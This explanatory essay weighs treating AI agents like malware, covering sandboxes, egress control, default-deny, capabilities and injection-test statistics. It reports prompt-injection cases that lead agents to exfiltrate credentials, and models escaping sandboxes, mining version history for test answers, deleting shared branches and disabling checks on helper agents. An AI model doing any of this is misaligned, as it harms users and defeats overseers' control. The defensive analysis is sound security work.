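# Treating AI agents as malware in security design: the case for and against denying access by default

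## What an AI agent is and how software is confined

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop by software that gives it tools, such as a command line, a browser or an email account. Its output can start programs, change files and send messages, whereas a chatbot's output is text for a person to read. Some security practitioners propose that organisations treat agents like malware, which is software written to harm or exploit the systems it runs on. They would isolate each agent and block its network access until someone grants it. Critics reply that these rules make agents much less useful, cost money, take up people's attention, and do not address the harm an agent can do with access it properly holds. Both sides draw on ideas from computer security that are decades older than language models.

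### One small job, step by step

A developer might ask a coding agent on her laptop to fix a failing test, upgrade the package that caused the failure, and open a pull request (a proposed change that the project's maintainers can review and merge). *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how one such agent, OpenAI's Codex CLI, works.

The model normally runs on a provider's servers. The software on the laptop, which engineers call the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note about the current folder and the developer's request. It sends the prompt over the internet with a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves the right to use a service. The agent therefore needs a network connection and a credential before it reads any files.

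The model replies with either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running the tests. The harness, not the model, runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. It repeats this until a reply contains no tool call. According to Bolin, a single turn can include hundreds of calls.

The first test run produces an error that points to an outdated package. The harness fetches the relevant files, the model writes an edit, and the harness saves it. To upgrade the package, a package manager then contacts a public registry, downloads code that the developer has never read, and may run an installation script that came with it. The tests run again, now executing the new code. Finally, the harness uploads the change to a code-hosting service using a second credential, the developer's own access token, and the model writes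 a closing message that the pull request is open.

These steps need different permissions. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), a paper on confining the code that agents run, points out that the installation needs network access and the right to write to the package folder, and that the test run after it should keep neither. On an unprotected laptop, both steps can reach everything the developer's account can, including the keys that log her in to other machines.

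"Putting the agent in a sandbox" is therefore ambiguous. A sandbox limits which files, networks and system functions a program can reach, but the phrase doesn't specify which program. Codex applies its sandbox only to commands from its built-in shell tool. Tools that the user adds run outside it and, as Bolin explains, have to enforce their own limits. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 account by the company that makes the Claude models, describes a desktop agent called Claude Cowork that at first ran its whole loop inside a virtual machine. When the virtual machine failed to start, the product was unusable, so the engineers moved the loop out and kept only code execution inside. In both products the model stays on a server throughout, and the sandbox confines some of the actions its output triggers.

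### Who or what causes the harm

Anthropic sorts the risks by source. One source is the user, who may be malicious or careless. A careless user might approve a destructive command without understanding it, or tell the agent to get around an annoying check.

The model itself can also be the source of harm, when the agent takes a harmful action that nobody requested. Anthropic reports that its models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task and have searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. In the company's view, better models make fewer plain mistakes but are also better at finding routes that no one thought to forbid, so they do not simply reduce this risk.

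The last is an outside attacker, who may attack the harness and its network connections, as with any software, or may use prompt injection, which is text that an agent reads and wrongly follows as instructions. Suppose the upgraded package includes a README file with a line that tells AI assistants to copy the developer's keys to a certain web address. The developer never opens the file, but the harness adds it to the prompt like any other tool output, and the model may act on that line as if she had typed it. Harnesses label the parts of a prompt by rank, so that the provider's instructions outweigh the user's, but training only makes a model likely to follow these labels, and no software enforces them.

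*Agentic AI Security*, a survey of attacks and defences by Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), calls the README case indirect injection because the attacker controls some third-party content. In direct injection, the attacker writes the agent's input. The underlying problem is older than either term. In a 1994 firewall guide, NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warned that data fetched by the new World Wide Web programs could contain instructions to those programs, including instructions to alter access controls. With an agent, such instructions can be written in ordinary prose.

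In practice, an attacker, a careless user and a compliant model can all contribute to the same failure. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed a colleague a prompt, and the colleague launched Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with it. The prompt contained an instruction, placed among routine setup steps, to read the user's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Security engineers call this exfiltration, which means sending data to someone who should not have it. Filters that look for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect, because the request came from the user.

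### Five ways of confining a program

Every program depends on a kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files, devices and the network. To open a file or start another process, a program makes a system call to the kernel. If a call can trigger a flaw in the kernel, the program may gain control of the whole machine. Methods of confining software differ mostly in which kernel receives these calls.

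An **operating-system sandbox** runs a program on the host's own kernel, which rejects any system call that a policy rules out. Claude Code uses this method, with a tool called Seatbelt on macOS and one called bubblewrap on Linux. The method adds little overhead. Wang and Zheng's Sandlock starts in about 6 milliseconds, which matters when an agent launches dozens of short commands a minute. But the program and host share the entire kernel as well as the hardware. The developers of gVisor, an open-source alternative, say such a program is one system call away from compromising the host, and Wang and Zheng say Sandlock is not meant to withstand kernel flaws.

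A **container** packages a program with the files and libraries it needs and gives it a separate view of the operating system that hides other applications. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) explains that the host's kernel provides the rest. Containers and sandboxes therefore both share a critical component, the kernel, with the host. A container usually ranks as tighter than a sandbox because it hides the rest of the machine by default, though a carefully tuned sandbox can be tighter than a carelessly configured container.

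**A container with an intermediate kernel**, such as gVisor, adds a layer between the confined program and the host's kernel. gVisor is an ordinary program that reimplements the Linux system calls in a language that rules out the most common class of memory errors. When a confined program requests its own process number, gVisor looks it up in a private table, and the host's kernel never receives the call. For some other requests, gVisor does call the host's kernel, but it uses only a short list of calls. The confined program therefore still shares the host's kernel, but indirectly. To break out, an attacker would need one flaw in gVisor and another in the host's kernel, and the two have no code in common. The drawback is that programs cannot use any Linux feature that gVisor's developers have not reimplemented. Anthropic runs code this way for users of claude.ai.

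A **virtual machine** (VM) is a simulated computer with its own full kernel. A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, separates them from each other and from the host. They still share the physical processor and memory, the hypervisor, and the code that imitates devices such as disks and network cards. Cloud providers rely on this boundary to separate customers whose code runs on the same hardware. The gVisor developers call virtual machines the gold standard of isolation but note that the host must set aside memory and boot an extra kernel. MicroVMs, stripped-down virtual machines built to start quickly and expose few features to attack, reduce this overhead. They can also start faster than software with weaker isolation. Wang and Zheng list a start-up time of about 100 milliseconds for Firecracker, a well-known microVM, compared with 200 for gVisor and 300 for a Docker container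 without administrator rights.

Running software in a virtual machine does not guarantee strong isolation. gVisor's *Security Model* warns that the code imitating a device can be more complex than a simple system call, and that flaws in it are just as dangerous. gVisor is an alternative to virtual machines, so its documentation may favor its own approach, but anyone choosing a hypervisor can check the claim about device code.

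A **physically separate machine** shares no kernel, hypervisor, processor or memory with the computer it is meant to protect. This also protects against hardware side channels, to which sandboxes and virtual machines are exposed. In these attacks, code infers another program's secrets from traces of that program's activity on a shared processor. The remaining risks are the network connection and any files and credentials that someone copies across.

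### Isolation and egress control

Isolation determines whether a program can reach the host or its neighbours, while egress control determines whom it can contact outside by restricting the traffic that leaves its machine or sandbox. People arguing about agents often call both "sandboxing", but a system can have either one without the other. An agent on a separate machine with an open internet connection cannot reach the developer's laptop, but it can send every file on its own machine to anyone. According to gVisor's documentation, a program in its sandbox can make network connections much as it could in a standard container, so operators have to set network policy separately.

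*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) distinguishes complete isolation from confinement. Complete isolation separates a system into compartments between which no information flows. Confinement gives a borrowed program access to data while ensuring that it cannot release the data. A coding agent is close to a borrowed program in that sense. Complete isolation would stop the job described above at the first step, because the harness could not reach the model. The developer wants something closer to confinement, with a few permitted ways to send data out.

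Each control also depends on the other. Operators usually enforce egress rules outside the program, in the host's kernel or in a proxy that forwards only permitted connections, so an agent that breaks out of its sandbox may also escape the network rules. Conversely, an agent with network access may find a vulnerable service on the host and attack it without needing a kernel flaw.

The emailed prompt at Anthropic did not require a break-out. The company's engineers concluded that only the environment could have stopped it, by blocking the outgoing connection or keeping the credentials folder out of the agent's reach. They use the second method in Claude Cowork, where the user's credentials stay in the host's password store and the virtual machine receives a session token that can be cancelled separately. Credentials kept outside the sandbox cannot be stolen from it, whichever of the three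 sources is behind the attempt. This reduces what the engineers call the blast radius, the most damage an agent could do with the access it has.

### Where default-deny comes from

A default-deny rule forbids everything that nobody has expressly permitted. The list of permitted destinations or actions is an allowlist. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the classic statement of the idea in their principle of fail-safe defaults, one of eight design principles for protecting information, which holds that access should be based on permission rather than exclusion. They argued that this makes mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator forgets to permit something a program needs, the program stops working and somebody complains, whereas forgetting to forbid something breaks nothing, so the gap can stay open for years.

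Under their principle of least privilege, every program and every user should work with only the privileges the job requires. Their main reason was to limit the damage from accident or error. Neither principle assumes that the program is hostile, whereas the word "malware" implies that it is. The same list also includes psychological acceptability, which requires protection to be easy enough for people to apply routinely and correctly. Critics of strict rules for agents can fairly cite that principle.

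Firewalls applied the rule to networks. NIST's 1994 guide compared a policy of permitting any service unless expressly denied with one of denying any service unless expressly permitted. It described the second as stronger and safer, but harder to implement and something that might burden users more. A typical site of the time still blocked incoming connections from the internet but let its own machines connect out. *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* (Scarfone and Hoffman, 2009), a later NIST guide, recommended that organisations generally block all traffic, both inbound and outbound, that their policy does not expressly permit, because they do not need it.

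That reason holds only if someone can say in advance what the organisation needs. An administrator can do so for a payroll server that contacts the same few machines every night. But Wang and Zheng observe that an agent's behaviour takes shape during the job, so an operator has to fix a static policy before anyone knows which commands will run. They propose letting the supervising software tighten the rules partway through, for example by withdrawing network access when installation ends and the tests begin. They caution that recognising a command by its name does not stop hostile code, which can rename or rewrite the tool, so the restrictions themselves have to contain it.

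## What it means to class an agent as malware

Calling a program malware goes further than denying it access by default, because people usually define malware by what its author meant it to do. JumpCloud's *The Agentic Identity Crisis*, a vendor's post urging a "malware mindset" towards agents, quotes a definition from ISO, the international standards body, that requires both malicious intent and the ability to cause harm. The post combines this with a NIST definition of agents as systems that can take autonomous actions with real effects, and concludes that agents do malicious things on their own. That doesn't follow, because the ability to act doesn't imply malicious intent. The argument supports only the weaker claim that an agent with the wrong permissions can do the same damage as malware, whatever anyone intended.

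That claim is enough to support the careful form of the proposal, which is a design assumption. The designer plans as if the agent may do the worst its access allows, and limits that access so that the organisation could tolerate the result. No protection may depend on the model behaving well. The designer doesn't have to settle what the agent wants, or whether it wants anything, and the assumption can be a sound planning rule even for an agent that never misbehaves.

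### Malicious, compromised, unpredictable and unverified code

Malicious code does harm because its author intended it to. Compromised code had an honest author, but an attacker now controls it. Unpredictable code can do things that nobody forecast, even with no attacker involved. Unverified code is code that nobody has checked, like most packages that a coding agent pulls from a public registry, and most of it is harmless.

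Agents remain unverified because nobody can read a model's parameters the way a reviewer reads source code. They are also unpredictable. In *IronCurtain*, the security engineer Niels Provos argues that language models drift from their instructions over a long conversation even when no one is attacking them, and that prompt injection exploits and speeds up this drift.

An agent that follows an injected instruction is compromised, but the term "malware" fits the attack better than the agent. Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) applies the term to attacks made of prompts, which it calls "promptware". In this account, the agent is comparable to an infected computer, and the attack has seven steps, starting when the malicious text enters the AI system.

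The careful form of the proposal depends only on the mildest of these conditions, that nobody can establish beforehand that the agent will behave. That is reason enough for the designer to plan for misbehaviour, even when test results are good. Alderson, in *AI safety vs security*, points out that engineers expect the fix for a known flaw to work every time, whereas training and filters only make bad behaviour rarer. In a benchmark chart that Alderson discusses, prompt injection still succeeded against the best-scoring model, Anthropic's Opus 5, 2% of the time when the attacker had 15 attempts.

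How strong the isolation must be depends on whether the designer assumes an unverified program or a skilled attacker. An unverified program may run into a limit by accident and stop there, while a skilled attacker looks for a flaw in the limit. An operating-system sandbox may be enough to contain the program, but containing the attacker calls for a microVM or a separate machine. People who agree on the careful form of the claim can therefore still disagree about what to build.

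### Who proposes it, and how far they go

*Inside the lethal trifecta*, from the security company Sophos, advises practitioners to "assume breach of the LLM." That means accepting that someone will compromise the model and limiting the damage with controls outside it, such as separate credentials, egress filtering, human approval and audit logs. Sophos compares this to a shift in malware defense about a decade ago, when defenders stopped trying to prevent every malicious program from running and began planning for the ones that would get through. In this comparison, the takeover of the agent corresponds to a malware infection.

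The NVIDIA team that tests AI systems by attacking them considers blocking outgoing traffic, except to known-good locations, a mandatory control for agents. This control denies network access by default without requiring any judgment about whether the agent is malicious.

Provos's IronCurtain is the best-known attempt to build a personal assistant along these lines. Help Net Security's *IronCurtain* (2026), a news report of 27 February, describes it as open-source software meant to stop agents from taking actions that the user has not specifically authorised. Intelligibberish's *IronCurtain* (2026), published the same day, says in its headline that the framework treats agents as "hostile by default". On his own page, Provos does not use that phrase or call agents malware. He defines an agent as secure when its actions match the intentions of the person who prompted it, and says this is hard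 to achieve "for reasons beyond malice".

IronCurtain's design is still strict. It runs an agent that needs a full command line in a container with no network connection and only two ways out. One leads to a trusted process that checks each requested action against a policy, then allows it, denies it or refers it to the user. The other leads to a proxy that carries requests to the model provider. The container holds a fake API key that looks valid, and the proxy replaces it with the real one in each request. The user writes the policy in plain English, for example that the agent may change local files freely but must ask before sending code to a remote server. IronCurtain compiles these sentences into fixed rules because a model asked to enforce them might block an action one day and approve it the next.

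When IronCurtain's trusted process refuses an action, it returns the reason, which Provos expects to help steer the model back towards the user's original intent. This fits badly with the idea of a hostile program, since explaining a rule to malware wouldn't improve its conduct. Provos also argues that the restrictions make an agent more trustworthy and so more usable, which partly answers the worry that assuming code is hostile sets people needlessly against their own tools. But IronCurtain is still a research prototype, and Provos offers no measurements of the gain in usability.

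A stronger form assumes that the agent may attack the container itself. For Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), an engineer at the security firm told GPT 5.6-Cyber, a model with advanced hacking skills, to break out of an ordinary virtual machine. The engineer counted three successful escapes, the last after the virtualisation software was rebuilt from the newest source code. The article concludes that designers should treat such agents as "an advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for a skilled attacker who pursues one target for a long time. Because the engineer ordered the escape, the test measured ability and gives little evidence of how often an agent would try it unasked. The model did not escape from Firecracker, the microVM, although it froze the machine Firecracker ran on. Even Trail of Bits assumes that the user of a capable agent will almost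 certainly want it to have some network access.

The strictest form of denying access by default allows an agent no outgoing network traffic. It gained supporters after agents inside OpenAI's training and evaluation systems reached the open internet in 2026 through their only permitted network exit (Green, 2026, *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*). Keirstead, a security expert, asked in the technology news site The Stack why OpenAI had not made outgoing traffic impossible. He noted that high-security tests commonly use a data diode, which passes data in only one direction. He wanted agents to request software packages from outside operators, who would place them in a read-only location. Alderson likewise thinks AI companies should test hacking skill only on machines with no internet access. Both proposals concern laboratories that deliberately measure dangerous abilities,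 so extending them to an assistant that books meetings would require further argument.

### What analysts do with real malware

Malware researchers let even known malware use a network, so classing an agent as malware need not mean cutting it off completely. *GQ* (Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues, 2011) describes a malware "farm" that the researchers had run for six years, in which they infected machines on purpose and watched what the malicious programs did. With an unrestricted connection, a sample would send spam, attack websites and harm strangers, but in full isolation it would almost surely do nothing of interest, because most such programs wait for orders from a server that their owner controls.

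Their method begins by blocking all contact with the outside world. The farm diverts all the sample's outgoing traffic to a "sink server", which accepts whatever arrives and gives no meaningful answer. The analysts study this traffic to work out which connections fetch the sample's orders and which carry out attacks. They then allow the connections that fetch orders, as narrowly as they can. If a sample collects its orders by requesting web pages, they might allow only requests for addresses of a similar form, since allowing all web traffic would also let through attacks on websites. They run the sample again, study what it tries next, and repeat until only the connections that fetch its orders reach the internet.

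Besides passing or blocking a connection, the farm can slow it down, send it to a different machine, rewrite its contents or impersonate the computer at the other end. Each infected machine has its own virtual network, and the operators manage the farm over a separate network. When a spam program is inactive for a set period, the farm can return the machine to a clean snapshot and infect it again. Some malware stops working when it detects a virtual machine, so the farm also includes physical computers, which it can wipe and reinstall in about six minutes.

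Two episodes show why the researchers kept blocking all traffic by default. In 2008 they were running part of Storm, a large network of hijacked computers. Published articles often said that the machines in Storm's relay layer did no harm themselves. The farm blocked their unexplained traffic anyway, and the sink server caught an attempt to use them to plant malicious code in other people's web pages. The following year the researchers let a different spam program send one test message to a Gmail server, because the program stopped working without a realistic reply. The message contained a recognisable greeting, and the farm's addresses ended up on a public blocklist, so the researchers withdrew the permission.

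Malware analysts have long started by blocking all network access, then adjusted the policy by hand for each need they observed. Kreibich and colleagues admit that this can take a lot of time. Later work tried to reduce this effort. *Towards Network Containment in Malware Analysis Systems*, by Graziano, Leita and Balzarotti, addressed the problem that a sample's behaviour depends on outside servers that change between runs and that the analyst does not control. *Safe and Automated Live Malware Experimentation on Public Testbeds*, by Alwabel, Shi and colleagues (2023), proposed automatic, fine-grained containment that would let novices run live samples safely.

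Kreibich and colleagues assumed in their 2011 design that a sample could not break out of its virtual machine, but Trail of Bits' test makes that hard to assume of the most capable models. Other practices also suit agents. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* recommends a dedicated virtual machine for each agent, which operators can snapshot, inspect and roll back, and a simulated environment in place of any system that resembles a live one. An agent's connection to its model provider is a lifeline like the one in GQ.

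### Where the comparison breaks down

An agent can be hard to tell from malware by its behaviour alone. In July 2026 Sophos published data on the credential-theft rules that agents had triggered in its security software. One rule, which detects programs decrypting the login data saved in a browser, accounted for 42.6% of the blocking detections by number of machines. GStack, a popular add-on that lets agents such as Claude Code operate a browser, often triggered this rule. The add-on decrypts the same stored browser data as password-stealing malware, but does so to carry out a task for the user.

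But an agent, unlike a malware sample, has a useful job. If a company blocks an agent's connection, someone's work may stop, whereas blocking a connection in GQ made an experiment somewhat less realistic. An agent's list of permitted traffic has to cover whatever the task turns out to require, rather than ending at the lifeline as GQ's could.

A malware sample also needs no credentials from the person who runs it. Trail of Bits describes the usual virtual machine for an agent as one that contains nothing of value. That is feasible for a coding experiment but often not for an assistant, because people have an assistant so that it can use things of value to them. IronCurtain's fake key reduces the problem, but the agent can still request anything the real key permits, so someone also has to write rules about which requests to allow.

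The most important difference between an agent and a malware sample may be that people use what the agent produces. They merge its code, open its spreadsheets and send its letters, whereas malware analysts read reports about a sample and install nothing it produces. The agent's work leaves the sandbox with permission and then takes effect with somebody else's access, and rolling back the virtual machine does not undo it. A company that copied malware-laboratory practice exactly would isolate the agent well but have no procedure for reviewing its output.

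Kreibich and colleagues tried to give each malware sample what looked like a normal network connection, because malware that detects its confinement may change its behaviour. By contrast, an agent's operator usually benefits from telling the agent that it is confined. An agent that knows the network is closed can ask for a file instead of looking for another route, although it won't necessarily do so.

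### Employee, confused deputy or tenant

People also compare agents to things other than malware, and those comparisons lead to different designs. An agent that reads a user's mail and drafts replies might receive an ordinary-looking enquiry from a stranger, with a last line that tells AI assistants to find the latest contract in the mailbox and copy its terms into the reply.

A designer who treats the agent as malware would give it copies of a batch of messages on a disposable machine that can connect only to the model. The agent would save drafts to a folder for the user to send. It could not email the contract to anyone or delete the mailbox. If the batch included the contract, the agent could still put the contract's terms into a draft, and the user would have to notice them before sending it.

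A designer who thinks of the agent as an employee or contractor would give it its own account, delegated access to the mailbox, written instructions about confidential material, and more freedom as its record improved. Managers already know how to do this, but much of what keeps employees honest and careful, such as fear of dismissal or the habit of asking a colleague about an odd request, has no clear counterpart in an agent. SC Media's *AI isn't the problem, we are*, a report from the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, quotes a speaker named McDaniel, who complained that companies hand agents keys without checking their intent, just as they give people passwords, and said that only humans should have passwords. Anthropic's engineers remark that a human contractor would also have carried out the emailed instructions that led Claude Code to send off cloud credentials. If so, treating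 the agent as a contractor doesn't justify relaxing the limits on what it can reach.

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing authority it properly holds. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by the systems designer Norm Hardy, introduced the term to describe an incident at a company that rented out computer time. A compiler, the program that translates source code for the machine, had permission to write usage statistics into a system folder. Users could also name a file to receive their debugging output. One user typed the name of the billing file, which was in the same folder. Because the compiler had the right to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the company's billing records. The compiler was not malicious, and confining it more tightly would not have helped, since it needed that folder to do its job. Hardy concluded that the compiler drew authority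 from two sources, the user and the system, and had no way to specify which one it was using. He proposed using capabilities, tokens that each identify a particular file and grant the right to use it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and typing the name of the billing file would have no effect.

The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025) calls language models an "inherently confusable deputy" because they do not separate instructions from data. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities as the answer for agents. The mail agent would get one token to read the stranger's thread and another to save a draft addressed to the stranger. The contract is in a different thread, for which the agent has no token, so the extra line could not make the agent read it. This approach fits the case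 better than the malware comparison does, because the danger comes from mailbox access that the user meant to give.

It has a limit that did not apply to Hardy's compiler. If answering the enquiry requires the contract, the user has to give the model both threads, and the model may then mix them up in a way that a correctly written compiler would not. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that for such cases the NCSC advises reducing the risk and the impact, and considering not using a language model where the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

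A designer who treats an agent as a cloud tenant would give each user's mail agent its own virtual machine, so that one customer's agent could never read another customer's mail. Cloud providers have long separated tenants this way, and Anthropic likewise describes security for claude.ai's code-running feature as protecting its own infrastructure and keeping tenants apart. But a tenant may do as it likes with its own data, so the mail agent could send a contract from its user's mail to a stranger without crossing any boundary the provider set out to defend.

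*Sandboxes Are Not Security*, an essay critical of agent platforms, bases its objection on this gap. It traces their sandboxes to services that ran strangers' code and had to keep it off the host. Those services had good reason to treat the code as the attacker. Agent platforms, it argues, then adopted the sandbox unchanged and presented it as their first security feature. The objection applies to anyone who isolates the mail agent and does nothing more. It is weaker against IronCurtain, which confines the program and also checks each action it requests.

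## The argument for denying network access by default

The case for closing an agent's network connection until someone opens it has four premises:

1. Nobody can guarantee what an agent will do.
2. Safeguards inside the model are probabilistic, so they make bad actions rarer without ruling them out.
3. People who have to approve an agent's actions stop reading what they approve.
4. A boundary outside the model holds whatever caused the bad action.

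The first three are reasons not to rely on the model or the user. They would support many kinds of external limits, but only the fourth leads to a rule about network access.

### Premise 1: nobody can guarantee what an agent will do

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of development) from a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to restructure a live database. No attacker was involved. Anthropic calls such actions overeager, meaning that the agent understands the goal and tries to help but goes further than the user would have approved. It distinguishes them from honest mistakes, such as assuming that a shared resource is a private test copy.

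More capable models have behaved more strangely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that an early version of Mythos Preview escaped a restricted environment and then posted about its escape on public websites. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that a later model, Mythos 5, created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub during a government evaluation in July 2026.

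Problems appear to be much rarer in ordinary use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, describes the company's monitoring of its own staff's use. The model sometimes worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, and very rarely launched helper agents with the checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single replies from the model), and in all of them the model was pursuing the user's task. If the same limit held elsewhere, an organisation whose agents produce 100,000 completions a day could still see up to ten such cases daily.

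One could object that other software and employees come with no guarantee either, and that agents are improving. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, released in November, showed a lower tendency to escape sandboxes in controlled tests. If the escape rate keeps falling, the lack of a guarantee may stop mattering.

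The first of two replies concerns the tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), cites a finding in the Mythos 5.2 system card. In 43% of audit transcripts, tools that read the model's internal states linked its recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or even the direction of the effect on the model's behaviour, so a good test result is weaker evidence about real work than it would be for a program that cannot tell a test from real work.

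The second reply is that risk depends on damage as well as frequency. Anthropic reports that training and safeguards have steadily lowered the chance of a failure, while the possible damage has grown with each new kind of access. In mid-2025 the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but by May 2026 it granted that access routinely. The premise requires only that a failure would be seriously damaging and that nobody can rule it out. The premise is equally true of an agent on an empty machine with no secrets, but there it justifies very little restriction.

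### Premise 2: safeguards in the model are probabilistic

In May 2026 Anthropic published two results that support the case for strict limits. On a benchmark from Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI systems by attacking them, prompt injection succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts. When the attacker had 100 attempts and adapted to earlier failures, the attack succeeded 5 to 6% of the time. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, the classifier, approves or blocks actions in place of the user. It caught about 83% of overeager actions before they ran.

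More recent prompt injection success rates are lower. In September, 0.1% of single attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, and the rate rose to 0.7% after ten attempts and 1.0% after 15. After 15 attempts, the rate was 9.2% for the strongest model from another company and between 24% and 53% for most others. Switching models may therefore change an operator's risk by a factor of 20 or more.

These percentages also depend heavily on which attacks the testers use. Alderson cites 2% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts, but the figure rose to 4.8% in the September system card, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports. The models' ranking can change too. Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 on that benchmark, but the result reversed when Gray Swan used an automated attacker that it had trained on 40 coding scenarios. That attacker succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts against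 Fable 5.1 and 2.68% against Opus 5 with extended reasoning switched on. Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely get to practise on their target like this.

The 83% figure has a narrower basis, 52 real overeager actions that Anthropic collected from its employees' sessions. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%. The figure also reflects a choice to accept more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. The classifier's fast first stage missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but would have blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower second stage reviews whatever the first one flags, which cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%.

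Suppose an agent attempts ten overeager actions during a long job, and the classifier catches each one independently with probability 0.83. The chance of catching all ten is 0.83 to the tenth power, or about 16%, so at least one gets through about 84% of the time.

That result depends heavily on the assumption that injection attempts succeed independently, and there is good reason to doubt it. If they did, 100 attempts at 0.1% each would succeed at least once 9.5% of the time, more than the 5 to 6% that Gray Swan measured. That gap alone doesn't settle the matter, because 0.1% is a rounded number and a true rate of 0.06% would produce the measured result without any dependence. Other tests give stronger evidence against independence. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for an older model, and the September system card gives them for Fable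 5.1 with probes, which scan what the agent reads for injected instructions.

| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Fable 5.1, coding, with probes | 2.05% | 200 per scenario | 39 of 40 scenarios | 18 of 40 scenarios |

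The average probably combines two kinds of situation: some in which the model resists nearly everything, and others in which the same weakness works repeatedly. The same is probably true of overeager actions. When Anthropic examined the classifier's misses, it found that the classifier had usually recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For instance, it took a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history. Such a misreading can let through every similar action in the session. The chance of at least one miss in ten actions is then lower than 84%, but the average is still 1.7 misses, so sessions that have any misses tend to have more of them.

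Because failures cluster in some deployments, many others will never have a problem, but an attacker who finds a weak one can use it repeatedly. The attacker can also send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises it.

The best evidence against the premise that safeguards are probabilistic comes from tests in which no attack succeeded. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that browser attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test by an outside company, Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 injection scenarios ten times each on three Claude models running in auto mode. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the models. If a safeguard never fails, it matters little whether it is called probabilistic. Sophos adds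 that the best-known injection attacks are still mostly research demonstrations, although it cites a Google study that found 32% more malicious attempts on public web pages in February 2026 than in the previous November.

Finding no successful attacks in a test does not show that none will succeed in use, however. If 4% of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 72 would still contain none about one time in twenty, and attackers do not choose their scenarios at random. Results from one setting also do not carry over to another. VentureBeat reported in February that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded, and by the 200th attempt attackers had succeeded 57.1% of the time even with extra safeguards on. Models have improved much since then, but graphical interfaces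 were still Fable 5.1's weakest setting in September, with attackers succeeding 4.1% of the time after 15 attempts. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks from the security vendor PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider.

### Premise 3: people who approve actions stop reading

Claude Code's original safeguard was to ask the user's permission before changing a file, running a command or using the network. It could read files without asking. Users approved about 93% of these requests by Anthropic's count in May, and 97% by its count in August.

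A high approval rate alone is weak evidence that users are inattentive, because most requests are harmless and an attentive user would approve nearly all of them too. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

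The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers stopped only six that it had allowed, so having a tired human review commands after the classifier would have raised the total blocked to 943.

The testers were working in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so a developer working with her own company's database might read more carefully. But developers' settings also suggest that many don't review requests closely. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off altogether, and 62% of users have at some point either done this or told the program to stop asking about shell commands.

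These results suggest replacing the approver, a remedy that doesn't involve the network. Anthropic did this in August, when it made auto mode the default on most of its plans for individuals and teams. In a review of sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. The objection is valid but limited. Approval fatigue shows that manual approval is a weak safeguard, but it doesn't show that a closed network should replace it.

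But an automatic approver is also a probabilistic safeguard, so premise 2 applies to it. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI for safety, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic describes the classifier as one layer of protection inside a sandbox, not a substitute for the sandbox, and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

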